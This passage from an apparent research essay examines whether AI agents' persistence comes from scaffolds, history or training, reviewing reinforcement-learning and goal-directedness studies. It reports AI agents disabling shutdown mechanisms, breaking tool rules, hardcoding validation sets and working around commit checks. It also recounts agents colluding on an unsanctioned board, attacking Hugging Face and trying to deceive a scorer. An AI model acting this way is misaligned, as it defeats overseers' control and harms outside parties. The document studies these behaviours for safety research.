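| | Chat format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement-trained checkpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The later training seems to add 60 percentage points in the chat format but only 25 in plain text. Some of the base checkpoint's low rate in the chat format may come from outputs that contain no usable command. The remedy is to test every checkpoint in both formats and count unusable outputs separately from decisions to stop. Small details of format can also spoil an experiment. Gumaan showed his models a short sample dialogue, and they copied its "you:" label into their replies, which his software rejected.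 This happened more often in some scaffolds than in others, so he had to set aside a full set of runs.

Differences in ability can look like differences in persistence, so the researcher should use failures after which every checkpoint is able to take the next step. The researcher can check this by telling each checkpoint to take that step, such as switching to a named mirror, and keeping only the cases where all of them succeed. The results then apply only to fairly easy steps.

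Experimenters also need to check whether each checkpoint can stop when the prompt tells it to. A base model has learned to continue documents but not to end a message, so after a failed install it may write another command, an imaginary result and a third command. Long output from a checkpoint that can't stop is not evidence of persistence.

Base models often ignore instructions, so researchers commonly put worked examples in their prompts. An example in which an agent retries after a timeout could prompt the behaviour being tested. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by giving their base models no examples. Many outputs were badly formatted or made no sense, but with enough samples the models still solved hard problems. This approach can show whether a base model can ever do something, but it would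 understate how often the model persists. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) used instruction-tuned models for comparison because base models might not follow the questions. This avoids unusable replies but leaves the base stage out of the comparison.

To test persistence, the researcher could write three sets of prompt examples: one without failures, one in which the agent retries and one in which it stops and reports the problem. The researcher would then give every set to every checkpoint. If the base checkpoint does whatever the examples show, its persistence comes from the prompt, and pretraining contributes little.

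Checkpoints should also be compared at the same sampling settings, and testing one setting may not be enough. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often models write "wait", a word that reasoning models often use before rechecking a step. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. On maths problems at a temperature of 1.0, Olmo 3's RL-Zero checkpoint wrote "wait" about 2.5 times as often as the base model. At 0.6, it wrote it 15 times as often. Both checkpoints used the same temperature in each comparison, but the apparent effect of training depended heavily on which temperature that was.

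The method of labelling outputs can reverse a trend. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences from the same two checkpoints. When these labels were weighted to represent all the text, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3 per cent in the base model to 15.9 per cent after reinforcement training. When a language model did the labelling, the share fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, mostly because it labelled sentences in the base model's text as revisions when the experts did not. A second judge's labels also showed a rise. Deciding whether an action counts as rerouting takes similar judgement, so people should check a sample from every checkpoint before relying on automatic labels.

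### What a base model has already learned

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero had an "aha moment" during training, when it learned to go back and re-evaluate its own steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave the base model 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote words such as "aha" and "wait" and phrases such as "verify the problem". R1-Zero did so more often, though its self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Testing R1-Zero alone would not have shown that the behaviour began before reinforcement training.

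Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" further back in Olmo 3, whose earlier checkpoints are public.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| After the main pretraining stage | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.03 |
| Base model | 4.94 |
| RL-Zero, trained on maths from the base model | 12.68 |
| Think, before reinforcement training | 3.86 |
| Think, after reinforcement training | 4.52 |

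The word became about a hundred times as frequent in mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected data. The developers had included reasoning traces in that data, where a model works through a problem step by step. So the "base" model had already learned from the kind of text that people associate with stages after pretraining.

If a base model did not already use the word "wait", training with rewards almost never introduced it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models that developers had trained with rewards directly from such bases. The models' accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still used "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Another 14 models started from bases that did not use the word but then learned from reasoning traces, and 13 of them began using it. The models compared also differ in other ways, and a model can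 reconsider a step without writing "wait". Still, the results give good reason to check the training data before attributing such behaviour to rewards.

A base checkpoint might also be persistent because its developer mixed in transcripts of agents recovering from failed commands, in which case its persistence would not show that ordinary text teaches the behavior. If the training data is open, a researcher can search for such transcripts and test a checkpoint from before the developer added them. Otherwise, it may be impossible to tell where the persistence came from. The one exception among the 18 models started from a Qwen3 base, and Kou and colleagues could not tell from the developers' description whether that base's pretraining had included reasoning traces.

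### Whether rewards add anything new

Reinforcement training might produce behaviour that was previously out of reach, or it might make existing behaviour more frequent. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent outputs solves a problem. If a model produces n outputs and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

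where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k outputs chosen from the n are all wrong.

A hypothetical example shows why k, the number of attempts per problem, matters. A base model solves every problem with probability 0.05 per attempt. After reinforcement training, it solves 60 per cent of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model scores 54 per cent and the base model 5 per cent. With 18 attempts, both score about 60 per cent. With 256, the base model solves practically every problem, while the trained model still solves only 60 per cent.

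Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in tests of maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard but solvable problems from another set, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the rewards had made correct reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

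For persistence, how often a checkpoint reroutes usually matters more than whether it ever does. Suppose a base checkpoint reroutes after 2 per cent of failures and a reinforcement-trained one after 80 per cent. An agent usually runs once, so a developer who deploys the trained checkpoint will see forty times as much rerouting. Pass@k with 256 draws would show almost no difference between the two, because the base checkpoint would almost certainly reroute at least once.

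Agents may also differ from models that answer in one reply. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) added a second limit, T, on the rounds of interaction in each attempt. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 expert demonstrations and another with rewards on the same 200 problems. The most demanding category was "bridge" questions, where the agent needs the result of one search to write the next. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

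| Problems | Starting model | After demonstrations | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the bridge questions, the gap between the rewarded model and the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent learned something new from the rewards. The evidence is weak, because the rewarded model gained only five problems and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. Even 64 attempts can miss a rare success, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all 64 about half the time.

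Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same pattern with more tasks, several training algorithms and up to 128 attempts. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the base model's limits remain "largely unbreached". Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the tasks. If a task needs 30 good steps in a row, a model that gets each step right with probability 0.8 completes it in 0.1 per cent of attempts, and would probably not complete it once in 128. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the model completes it in 21 per cent. The agent can then finish tasks that were practically out of reach, even though training has only made it more reliable at steps it could already take.

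Zhu and colleagues report some evidence for this account. The starting model assigned the trained model's actions probabilities not much lower than those of its own actions. But whole successful runs by the trained model were far more probable under the trained weights than under the original ones, though part of that difference may come from changes in wording, because the calculation includes all of the model's reasoning text. Similarly, a modest rise in the chance of continuing after each failure could turn an agent that nearly always gives up into one that works for an hour.

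### Reactions to an injected error

Kou and colleagues also tested how Olmo 3 checkpoints react to a mistake. They took the opening steps of correct maths solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and let each checkpoint continue from both versions. The base model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1 per cent of the openings with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. For the final RL-Zero checkpoint, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent.

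A standard measure from the study of perception combines the two rates:

d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate without an error),

where z converts a probability into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the trained checkpoint distinguished errors from correct steps better, as well as writing the word more often in general. A study of persistence could calculate the same quantity from the rate of further attempts after recoverable failures and after failures that no attempt can fix. This would separate a checkpoint that had learned when to continue from one that had merely learned to continue more.

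Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing persistence. They compared an agent before and after reinforcement training, at identical states, in two settings. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, and the researchers could calculate the exact value of each possible move. In DeepCoder-MT, a programming task, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. The researchers drew equal numbers of states from each checkpoint's runs, so that neither checkpoint had the advantage of seeing more of its own history.

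At ordinary states, the trained checkpoint chose the better action in only 42.8 per cent of cases in FrozenLake and 46.8 per cent in DeepCoder-MT. When the researchers injected an error just before the decision, by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having another model damage the program in DeepCoder-MT, it chose the better action in 65.7 and 67.3 per cent of cases. It also finished more tasks from these states, 51.3 per cent against 38.6 in FrozenLake and 38.5 against 22.9 in DeepCoder-MT.

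Reinforcement training made the model better at recovering from errors but did not improve its average step. Both checkpoints started from the same states, so differences in how they reached those states can't explain this result. The training helped only when the agent had enough turns left to recover. With the full limit of ten turns, the share of programming problems that the agent solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 48.3 per cent before training to 59.0 per cent after. With a quarter of that limit, the share fell from 34.0 to 29.2 per cent.

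Recovering well is different from being unwilling to give up, however, and none of these studies reports how often an agent persists at each stage of training. Zhu and colleagues scored the quality of the actions and the final result, but did not count how often either checkpoint retried, rerouted or stopped. Kou and colleagues counted words in maths solutions, and Zhai and colleagues counted solved problems. Zhu and colleagues call their starting model "base", but its name, Qwen3-4B, appears to refer to a version that its developers had already trained beyond text prediction. Their comparison therefore covers only additional reinforcement training and does not show what pretraining and demonstrations contributed.

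### A stage is more than its data

Even a perfect comparison of stages would not isolate the effect of the training data, because moving from demonstrations to rewards changes the objective and usually the amount of computation, as well as the texts.

Zhai and colleagues controlled for this more carefully than most by training both copies on the same 200 problems. They argue that the learning signal, not exposure to data, explains why rewards expanded what the agent could do on bridge questions while demonstrations reduced it. The difference is fairly clear, since the rewarded copy solved nine problems that the other missed and missed only one that the other solved. But the two copies learned from different texts. The demonstration-trained copy learned from 200 expert runs, while the rewarded copy learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts, eight per problem in each of ten passes. The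 researchers built the expert runs from annotations of the relevant facts, so those runs probably contained no useless searches. The copy that learned from them may have done worse because it never saw what to do after a search failed.

Two reinforcement runs can also have different effects. Kou and colleagues applied their own training recipe to the Olmo 3 base model. After 400 steps, the frequency of "wait" had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas at the same point in the developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times. A researcher with only one of these runs might have mistaken an effect of the recipe for a general effect of reinforcement training.

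The effect may also depend on the earlier training stages. In Olmo 3, the frequency rose by 17 per cent when reinforcement training followed training on demonstrations and preferences, but more than doubled when reinforcement training started from the base model. The recipes for the two lines differ, so the order of the stages may not fully explain the difference. Each released checkpoint also comes from a single training run, so sampling more outputs makes the estimate for that checkpoint more precise but doesn't show whether a second run would give the same result.

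### Training copies of one checkpoint

A cleaner test starts with one checkpoint and trains several copies that differ in a single ingredient. To test the influence of recovery episodes, in which an agent fails and then succeeds by trying again, a developer could take these steps:

1. Find the recovery episodes in a set of demonstrations.
2. Train some copies on the full set.
3. Train other copies on a set in which episodes without failures replace the recovery episodes, with the same tasks and the same total number of tokens.
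4. Repeat each version with several random seeds.
5. Give all the copies the same saved failures and compare how often they try again.

The replacements matter because recovery episodes tend to come from hard tasks. If the developer deleted these episodes without replacing them, the copies' training would also include fewer solutions to hard problems, and the copies might give up more often because they lacked skill. It would also be useful to train copies on episodes in which the agent fails and then stops with an honest report. Their training data would contain as many failures as the data with recoveries, but a different response to them.

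In the closest experiment, which is on reasoning, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* reports that both models started with low scores, but after identical reinforcement training Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

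Qwen's base model already backtracked, meaning that it abandoned an approach that was not working and tried another, while Llama's rarely did. Because the models could have differed in many other ways, Gandhi and colleagues trained copies of Llama on solutions written to include backtracking, alone or with other habits such as checking results, before reinforcement training. These copies then improved about as much as Qwen. Two control groups, trained on solutions with either no reasoning or meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning, stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer text alone was not enough. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

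The researchers obtained a similar improvement by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen because they showed such habits, so the habits don't have to come from examples of the game. Their results suggest that rewards and earlier data act jointly, as training and scaffold do in the invented example of the "continue" message. Rewards can strengthen backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks and succeeds. However, the experiments studied backtracking within a single reply to a small puzzle, without tools or real obstacles, and used a language model to identify the habits.

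Training a model on filler can change its behaviour. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen on solutions with empty reasoning, it stopped using the habits it already had. If an experiment on recovery episodes uses filler to equalise token counts, it could therefore reduce persistence by teaching the model to write filler.

Reinforcement training can also remove a habit that a model learned from fine-tuning data. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small maths model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement training, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. The solutions had also become much shorter, but the word disappeared in another run with a higher length limit too. Backtracking may have survived in Llama because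 it helped to win the game, whereas the maths model evidently did not need the word. Testing an agent only after fine-tuning could therefore give a poor idea of how persistent it will be after reinforcement training.

The rewards themselves can be the ingredient that varies. Suppose that an agent has met a failure and the task is impossible with probability q. If the task is possible, continuing succeeds with probability s and earns a reward of 1. An honest stop on an impossible task earns r, and everything else earns nothing. The expected rewards are

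continuing: (1 − q) × s

stopping: q × r.

If developers reward only success, r is zero, and continuing is better whenever there is any chance of success. With q = 0.8 and s = 0.5, continuing earns 0.10 on average, while stopping earns 0.80 if r is 1. To test Chen and colleagues' suspicion that rewards for passing tests make coding agents over-persistent, a developer could train copies of one checkpoint with r = 0 and r = 1 on the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks. Some failures would have to clear on a retry, as in their benchmark.

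Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment of this general type. They trained copies of the same starting model with the same settings except for the turn limit. Some copies always had the full number of turns, while the others had a limit that varied at random from a tenth of that number to all of it. Unfinished attempts received no reward, so long recoveries often went unrewarded in the second group. When tested with a quarter of the usual turns, the four-billion-parameter model solved 38.1 per cent of DeepCoder-MT problems in at least one of eight attempts if it had been trained with varied limits, and 29.2 per cent if it had been trained with the fixed limit. With all ten turns, the shares were 61.2 and 59.0 per cent. The copies trained with varied limits may have learned to make fewer mistakes, recover faster or give up sooner, and counting their retries would help to tell which. The prompt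 also told the agents how many turns remained, so it would be worth repeating the test without that information.

### OpenAI's training on remembered instructions

OpenAI reports that its long-running model stayed aligned for longer after being trained to remember instructions, as one would expect if forgetting them had been part of the problem. But the company gives no figures and does not describe a comparison model. In the same programme of work, it also took other steps to make the model less likely to take unwanted actions, and added new evaluations and monitoring. Any further training might have changed the model's behaviour, whether or not it concerned memory. A controlled experiment would train two copies of the checkpoint on equally long tasks and require only one copy to recall an early instruction near the end.

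It is also unclear whether the model became less persistent. A model that follows the rule to publish only on an internal channel might still make just as many attempts when that channel fails. To find out, OpenAI would have to run both copies in the same scaffold, block a permitted action in some tasks and a forbidden one in others, and count the further attempts in each.

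## What the source of persistence shows about goals

Suppose a researcher removes part of a scaffold and the agent stops persisting. It may seem to follow that the model never had a goal, and that the scaffold only made it look as if it did. The question has practical weight, because a developer can delete a rule from a scaffold, while a goal in the weights would follow the model into every product that uses it. The argument has three premises:

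1. An agent that varies its means toward a fixed end probably has a goal.
2. If the agent stops persisting when a researcher removes the scaffold, the model did not supply the persistence.
3. A part of the agent that does not supply the persistence does not have the goal.

If all three hold, the model lacks the goal. But each of them can fail.

### Varying means as evidence of a goal

James treated the pursuit of a fixed end by varying means as the mark of mind, but habit can produce the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues cite a distinction from psychology between goal-directed actions, which people choose for their outcomes, and habits, which depend relatively little on what the outcome is worth. One way to tell the two apart is to make the outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour stops.

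This would also work for the package agent. After the mirror fails, the researcher could tell the agent that a colleague has already run the tests and sent the user the results, without telling it to stop. An agent that was installing the package to get those results should drop the installation. If it builds the package from source anyway, it may have learned to follow one failed install with another. The researcher would also need a neutral message of the same length as a control, since any interruption might make the agent stop.

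An agent that passes this test has a goal, but it may be unclear which one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a mouse that runs toward cheese in a maze. The mouse may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path fits all three. The package agent may be working toward an installed package, a set of test results or a satisfied user. To find out which, a researcher has to create a situation in which these goals call for different actions, for example by deleting the tests while the package is still missing.

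Giving up is weaker evidence than persisting, since an agent that has the goal may still lack the skill to find another route.

### Necessary parts, whole systems and learned habits

Without the scaffold's loop, every model stops after one reply. The loop is therefore necessary for persistence, but it does not affect whether the model outputs another install command or a message that it cannot continue. By contrast, a scaffold rule that switches to a mirror after every failed install determines the next route. Removing either the loop or the rule stops the persistence it produces. Testing other models in the same scaffold helps to distinguish the two cases, because with the rule even a model that always gives up would appear to reroute once.

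The goal often comes from the user's request rather than from the model or the scaffold. In the package example, the user asked for the tests, and the same model would have pursued something else after a different request. "The model has the goal" can therefore mean that the weights favour one outcome across many requests, or only that the model takes up whatever goal the prompt contains. Experimenters can tell which is true by changing the request, but not by removing the scaffold.

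A goal may also belong to the whole system. In Gai and colleagues' route-finding example, the model only looks up links, but together it and the scaffold try route after route until they reach the destination, which neither would do alone. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals need not be intrinsic to agents. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow, so its surroundings partly determine its goal. Their argument concerns environments, but it extends naturally to scaffolds.

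Under this view, even a short script that repeats a download until it succeeds would have a goal. That is harmless as long as nobody uses the system's goal to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, because the same weights in a different scaffold make a different system.

Training can also move persistence from the scaffold into the model. Suppose a scaffold reminds the model after each failure to look for another route, and the developer trains the next checkpoint on successful runs from that scaffold. The new checkpoint may look for another route without the reminder. A researcher who removed the reminder from the old agent would correctly trace its persistence to the scaffold, but that finding would not apply to the new checkpoint. This is a realistic possibility because Guo and colleagues describe a trend of training planning and error recovery into the weights.

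### Three views on measuring goal-directedness

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares the agent's average score, R, with the score of random actions, R₀, and with the score R* that the agent would get if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Testing the agent on each part of the task separately gives an estimate of R*, the result it could achieve by making full use of its skills. In one task, the agent has to find the two tallest blocks with a noisy measuring tool and stack them. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and an agent builds one of 16 cm when its measuring skill would have allowed 17 cm. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice. A less skilled agent that also builds 16 cm,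 but could not have done better, scores 1, so the measure does not penalise an agent for lacking ability.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model.

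The similar rankings support that view, but the experiment varied the tasks and not the scaffold. The researchers also excluded runs that did not finish within about 100 steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring performance, but it could remove some of the most persistent runs.

The formula also fails on impossible tasks in which only success earns a score, which is where persistence is easiest to see. Every strategy scores zero, so both R* and R₀ are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point about a mouse in a maze without cheese. Random wandering does as well as any other strategy, so the mouse's performance cannot show whether it is looking for cheese.

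Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine both a model's behaviour and its internal activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of open squares and walls toward a goal square. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's activations to predict what each square contains. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area but were less reliable about walls.

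The researchers checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded maps. Averaged over grid sizes, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Still, this suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. An agent that keeps walking into a wall might look stubborn in a log, but its internal map may show no wall there.

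A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Arghal and colleagues also edited the activations. The agent's choices changed only when they edited all layers at once, either at the grid squares in the input or just before the answer. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. They consider the causal link between the decoded maps and the behaviour unproven.

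Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They also argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about language models, because the networks and tasks were artificial and Arghal and colleagues worked with activations, not raw weights. But Arghal and colleagues decoded the position of a goal already given in the prompt, which is much easier than discovering an unknown goal.

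The disagreement matters less for tracing persistence than for deciding whether to call it a goal. If an agent tries again in 70 per cent of runs after a scaffold swap, that rate is the same under every definition of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard list persistence among the features that researchers can study in simulations without attributing mental states. They object to inferring a goal from the rate, and anyone who does so should state which definition they are using.

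### Testing explanations by changing the situation

Model forensics is the study of why a model did something worrying. The 2026 post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the case for it and distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. An action is misaligned if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. The paper *Model Incrimination* develops the method in six test environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to form hypotheses. They then edit the prompt or environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts.

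In several cases in the post, a model got round an obstacle. In one, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool but broke this rule when the tool was corrupted. The behaviour, which could have been explained as deception, disappeared when the instructions also covered what to do if the tool did not work. In another, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. They stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models may still have had the goal of finishing, but in these settings it did not override a clear instruction.

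Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to improve a prompt so that an older model, GPT-3.5, would become better at maths in general. Kimi often hardcoded the validation set (the problems provided for checking progress), which does not improve maths ability in general. It stopped when a change to the scaffold made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, not a deliberate attempt to game the score.

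The case also suggests that a behavior can disappear with the scaffold and still come from the model. Kimi goes back to hardcoding without the required note. But the note was only about a risk, and Kimi changed its approach after writing it. The note seems to have brought out a disposition to solve the problem properly that was already in the weights.

However, a question about hardcoding also suggests that someone disapproves of it, and a model aiming for a high score might stop for that reason. Having the model write a note about an unrelated risk instead would show whether the extra writing alone was enough to make it stop. It would also help to vary whether the model has reason to think anyone will read the note.

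Another investigation shows that an agent can work around an obstacle without being strongly committed to its goal. Kimi had to add an automatic check to a software project and commit the change, but existing errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, it found a workaround instead of fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the investigators described the situation as someone else's, Kimi never said that the errors should be left alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. It also did not choose a narrower review to hide the workaround. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They cautioned that their test could have missed concealment.

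An experiment that removes one cause at a time can miss others. Aditya and Gerson studied a setting in which Kimi K2.5 edited an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. In 65 per cent of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, and removing several likely causes together lowered it to about 3 per cent. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after the stronger causes were removed.

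Aditya and Gerson also traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model acting consistently with earlier behaviour that they had written into its history. The other models they studied did not do this. An agent could keep pursuing a blocked outcome for the same reason, and a researcher who did not change its history might mistake that consistency for a goal.

### Automating the search for causes

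Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of investigation in a pipeline called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. Another language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
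4. A separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min", which the function did not use as a maximum and a minimum. The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it.

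Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the effect of such edits. They gave a language model the transcript and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

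This matters for claims about goals because such claims usually imply a prediction. As Karvonen and colleagues point out in Anthropic's summary of the work, learning that a model viewed a bypass of its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have attempted the bypass without that belief. They treat causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. The behaviours they studied were mostly simple, so the tools may do better on more complex ones.

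CHIVE's explanations concern the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude the model's internal computation and its training data. To study persistence, the pipeline could edit a saved history that ends in a failure and count how many more attempts the agent makes. This could show which parts of the input keep an agent going, but tracing its persistence to training would still require comparing checkpoints.

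### From results to conclusions

The table assumes enough runs to detect a meaningful change, and failures after which the agent is able to take another route.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence stops when a researcher removes one scaffold part | That part is necessary in this agent | Whether it chooses the next action or only allows one |
| Every model persists in one scaffold and none does in the others | That scaffold supplies something decisive | Whether the whole system has a goal |
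| Persistence survives scaffold swaps but not history edits | The record of earlier events sustains it | Whether the model copies the record or learns from it |
| It survives scaffold swaps and history edits, but not new kinds of obstacle | The weights favour further attempts after familiar failures | How far the response extends |
| It survives scaffold swaps, history edits and new obstacles | The weights favour some outcome across a range of situations | Which outcome, and whether its value matters |
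| It survives all of these but stops when the outcome becomes worthless | The model pursues that outcome in the tested range, which many would call having a goal | How the model represents the outcome, if it does |
| It stops when the instructions become clearer | Ambiguity contributed to it | Whether a clear instruction would also work in a harder case |
| It rises between two checkpoints given the same saved failures | The training between them strengthened it | Which ingredient of the training did so |

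No row in the table shows that the model has no goal at all. An experiment can show that a particular goal does not explain a particular behaviour, but the model may still pursue that goal in other circumstances.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the benchmark would score them.

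About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of what the investigators call a "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. That share depends partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so it does not by itself show that the internal model was more inclined to attack. If the internal model had made up 95 per cent of all the agents, one would expect the same share among the attackers even if both models were equally inclined to attack.

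The transcripts allow a rough comparison among agents that found the board. A search for such agents returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 95 per cent of the 700 attackers ran on the internal model, about 62 per cent of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 29 per cent of Sol's. But timing could explain much of this gap. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent joined. If one model's runs ended earlier, its agents would have had fewer chances to join, even if they were just as likely to join when given the chance.

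The tasks and budgets also encouraged persistence. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Some had budgets that let them run for many days. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers the benchmark expected. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent much of their later work trying to deceive it.

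It is also unclear what goal the agents were pursuing. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. They could have been trying to get a high score, acting on a tendency to help other agents, or obeying requests on the board. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI's training had taught agents to work together in some situations, which might explain why they took on such requests.

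The evidence favours misalignment over a simple mistake, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines the terms. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and then continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements are good evidence that the agents recognised the limit, but weaker evidence of why they ignored it, because a model's stated reasons may not be the causes of its behaviour.

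The investigators had no access to the internal model, so they could not run experiments on it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Several questions about what caused the behaviour therefore remain open. The experiments below would need a sealed environment with simulated outside services.

| Possible source | Experiment | Result that would support it |
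|---|---|---|
| The internal model's weights | Run it, Sol and an earlier model in the same scaffold with the same tasks and budgets | The internal model goes beyond the permitted means much more often |
| Impossible tasks | Assign matched solvable and impossible tasks at random | Agents do so mainly on the impossible ones |
| Long budgets | Vary the budget at random and tell only some agents what it is | Agents with more time go further, or those told of a large budget stop less often |
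| Messages from other agents | Replay from just before an agent finds the board, with real messages, neutral ones or none | Agents join mainly after reading the real messages |
| The false belief about scoring | Tell some agents how scoring really works | Those agents stop trying to deceive the scorer |
| Training | Compare checkpoints at the same saved failures, then train copies with and without the suspected ingredient | Only copies with the ingredient become more persistent |
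| A goal of scoring well | Tell some agents that their score is already final | They stop, while agents that receive a neutral message continue |

If an agent keeps helping others after it has its final score, that would suggest it has a goal other than its score or is obeying the requests on the board. Removing the requests but leaving the information there would help to separate these explanations.

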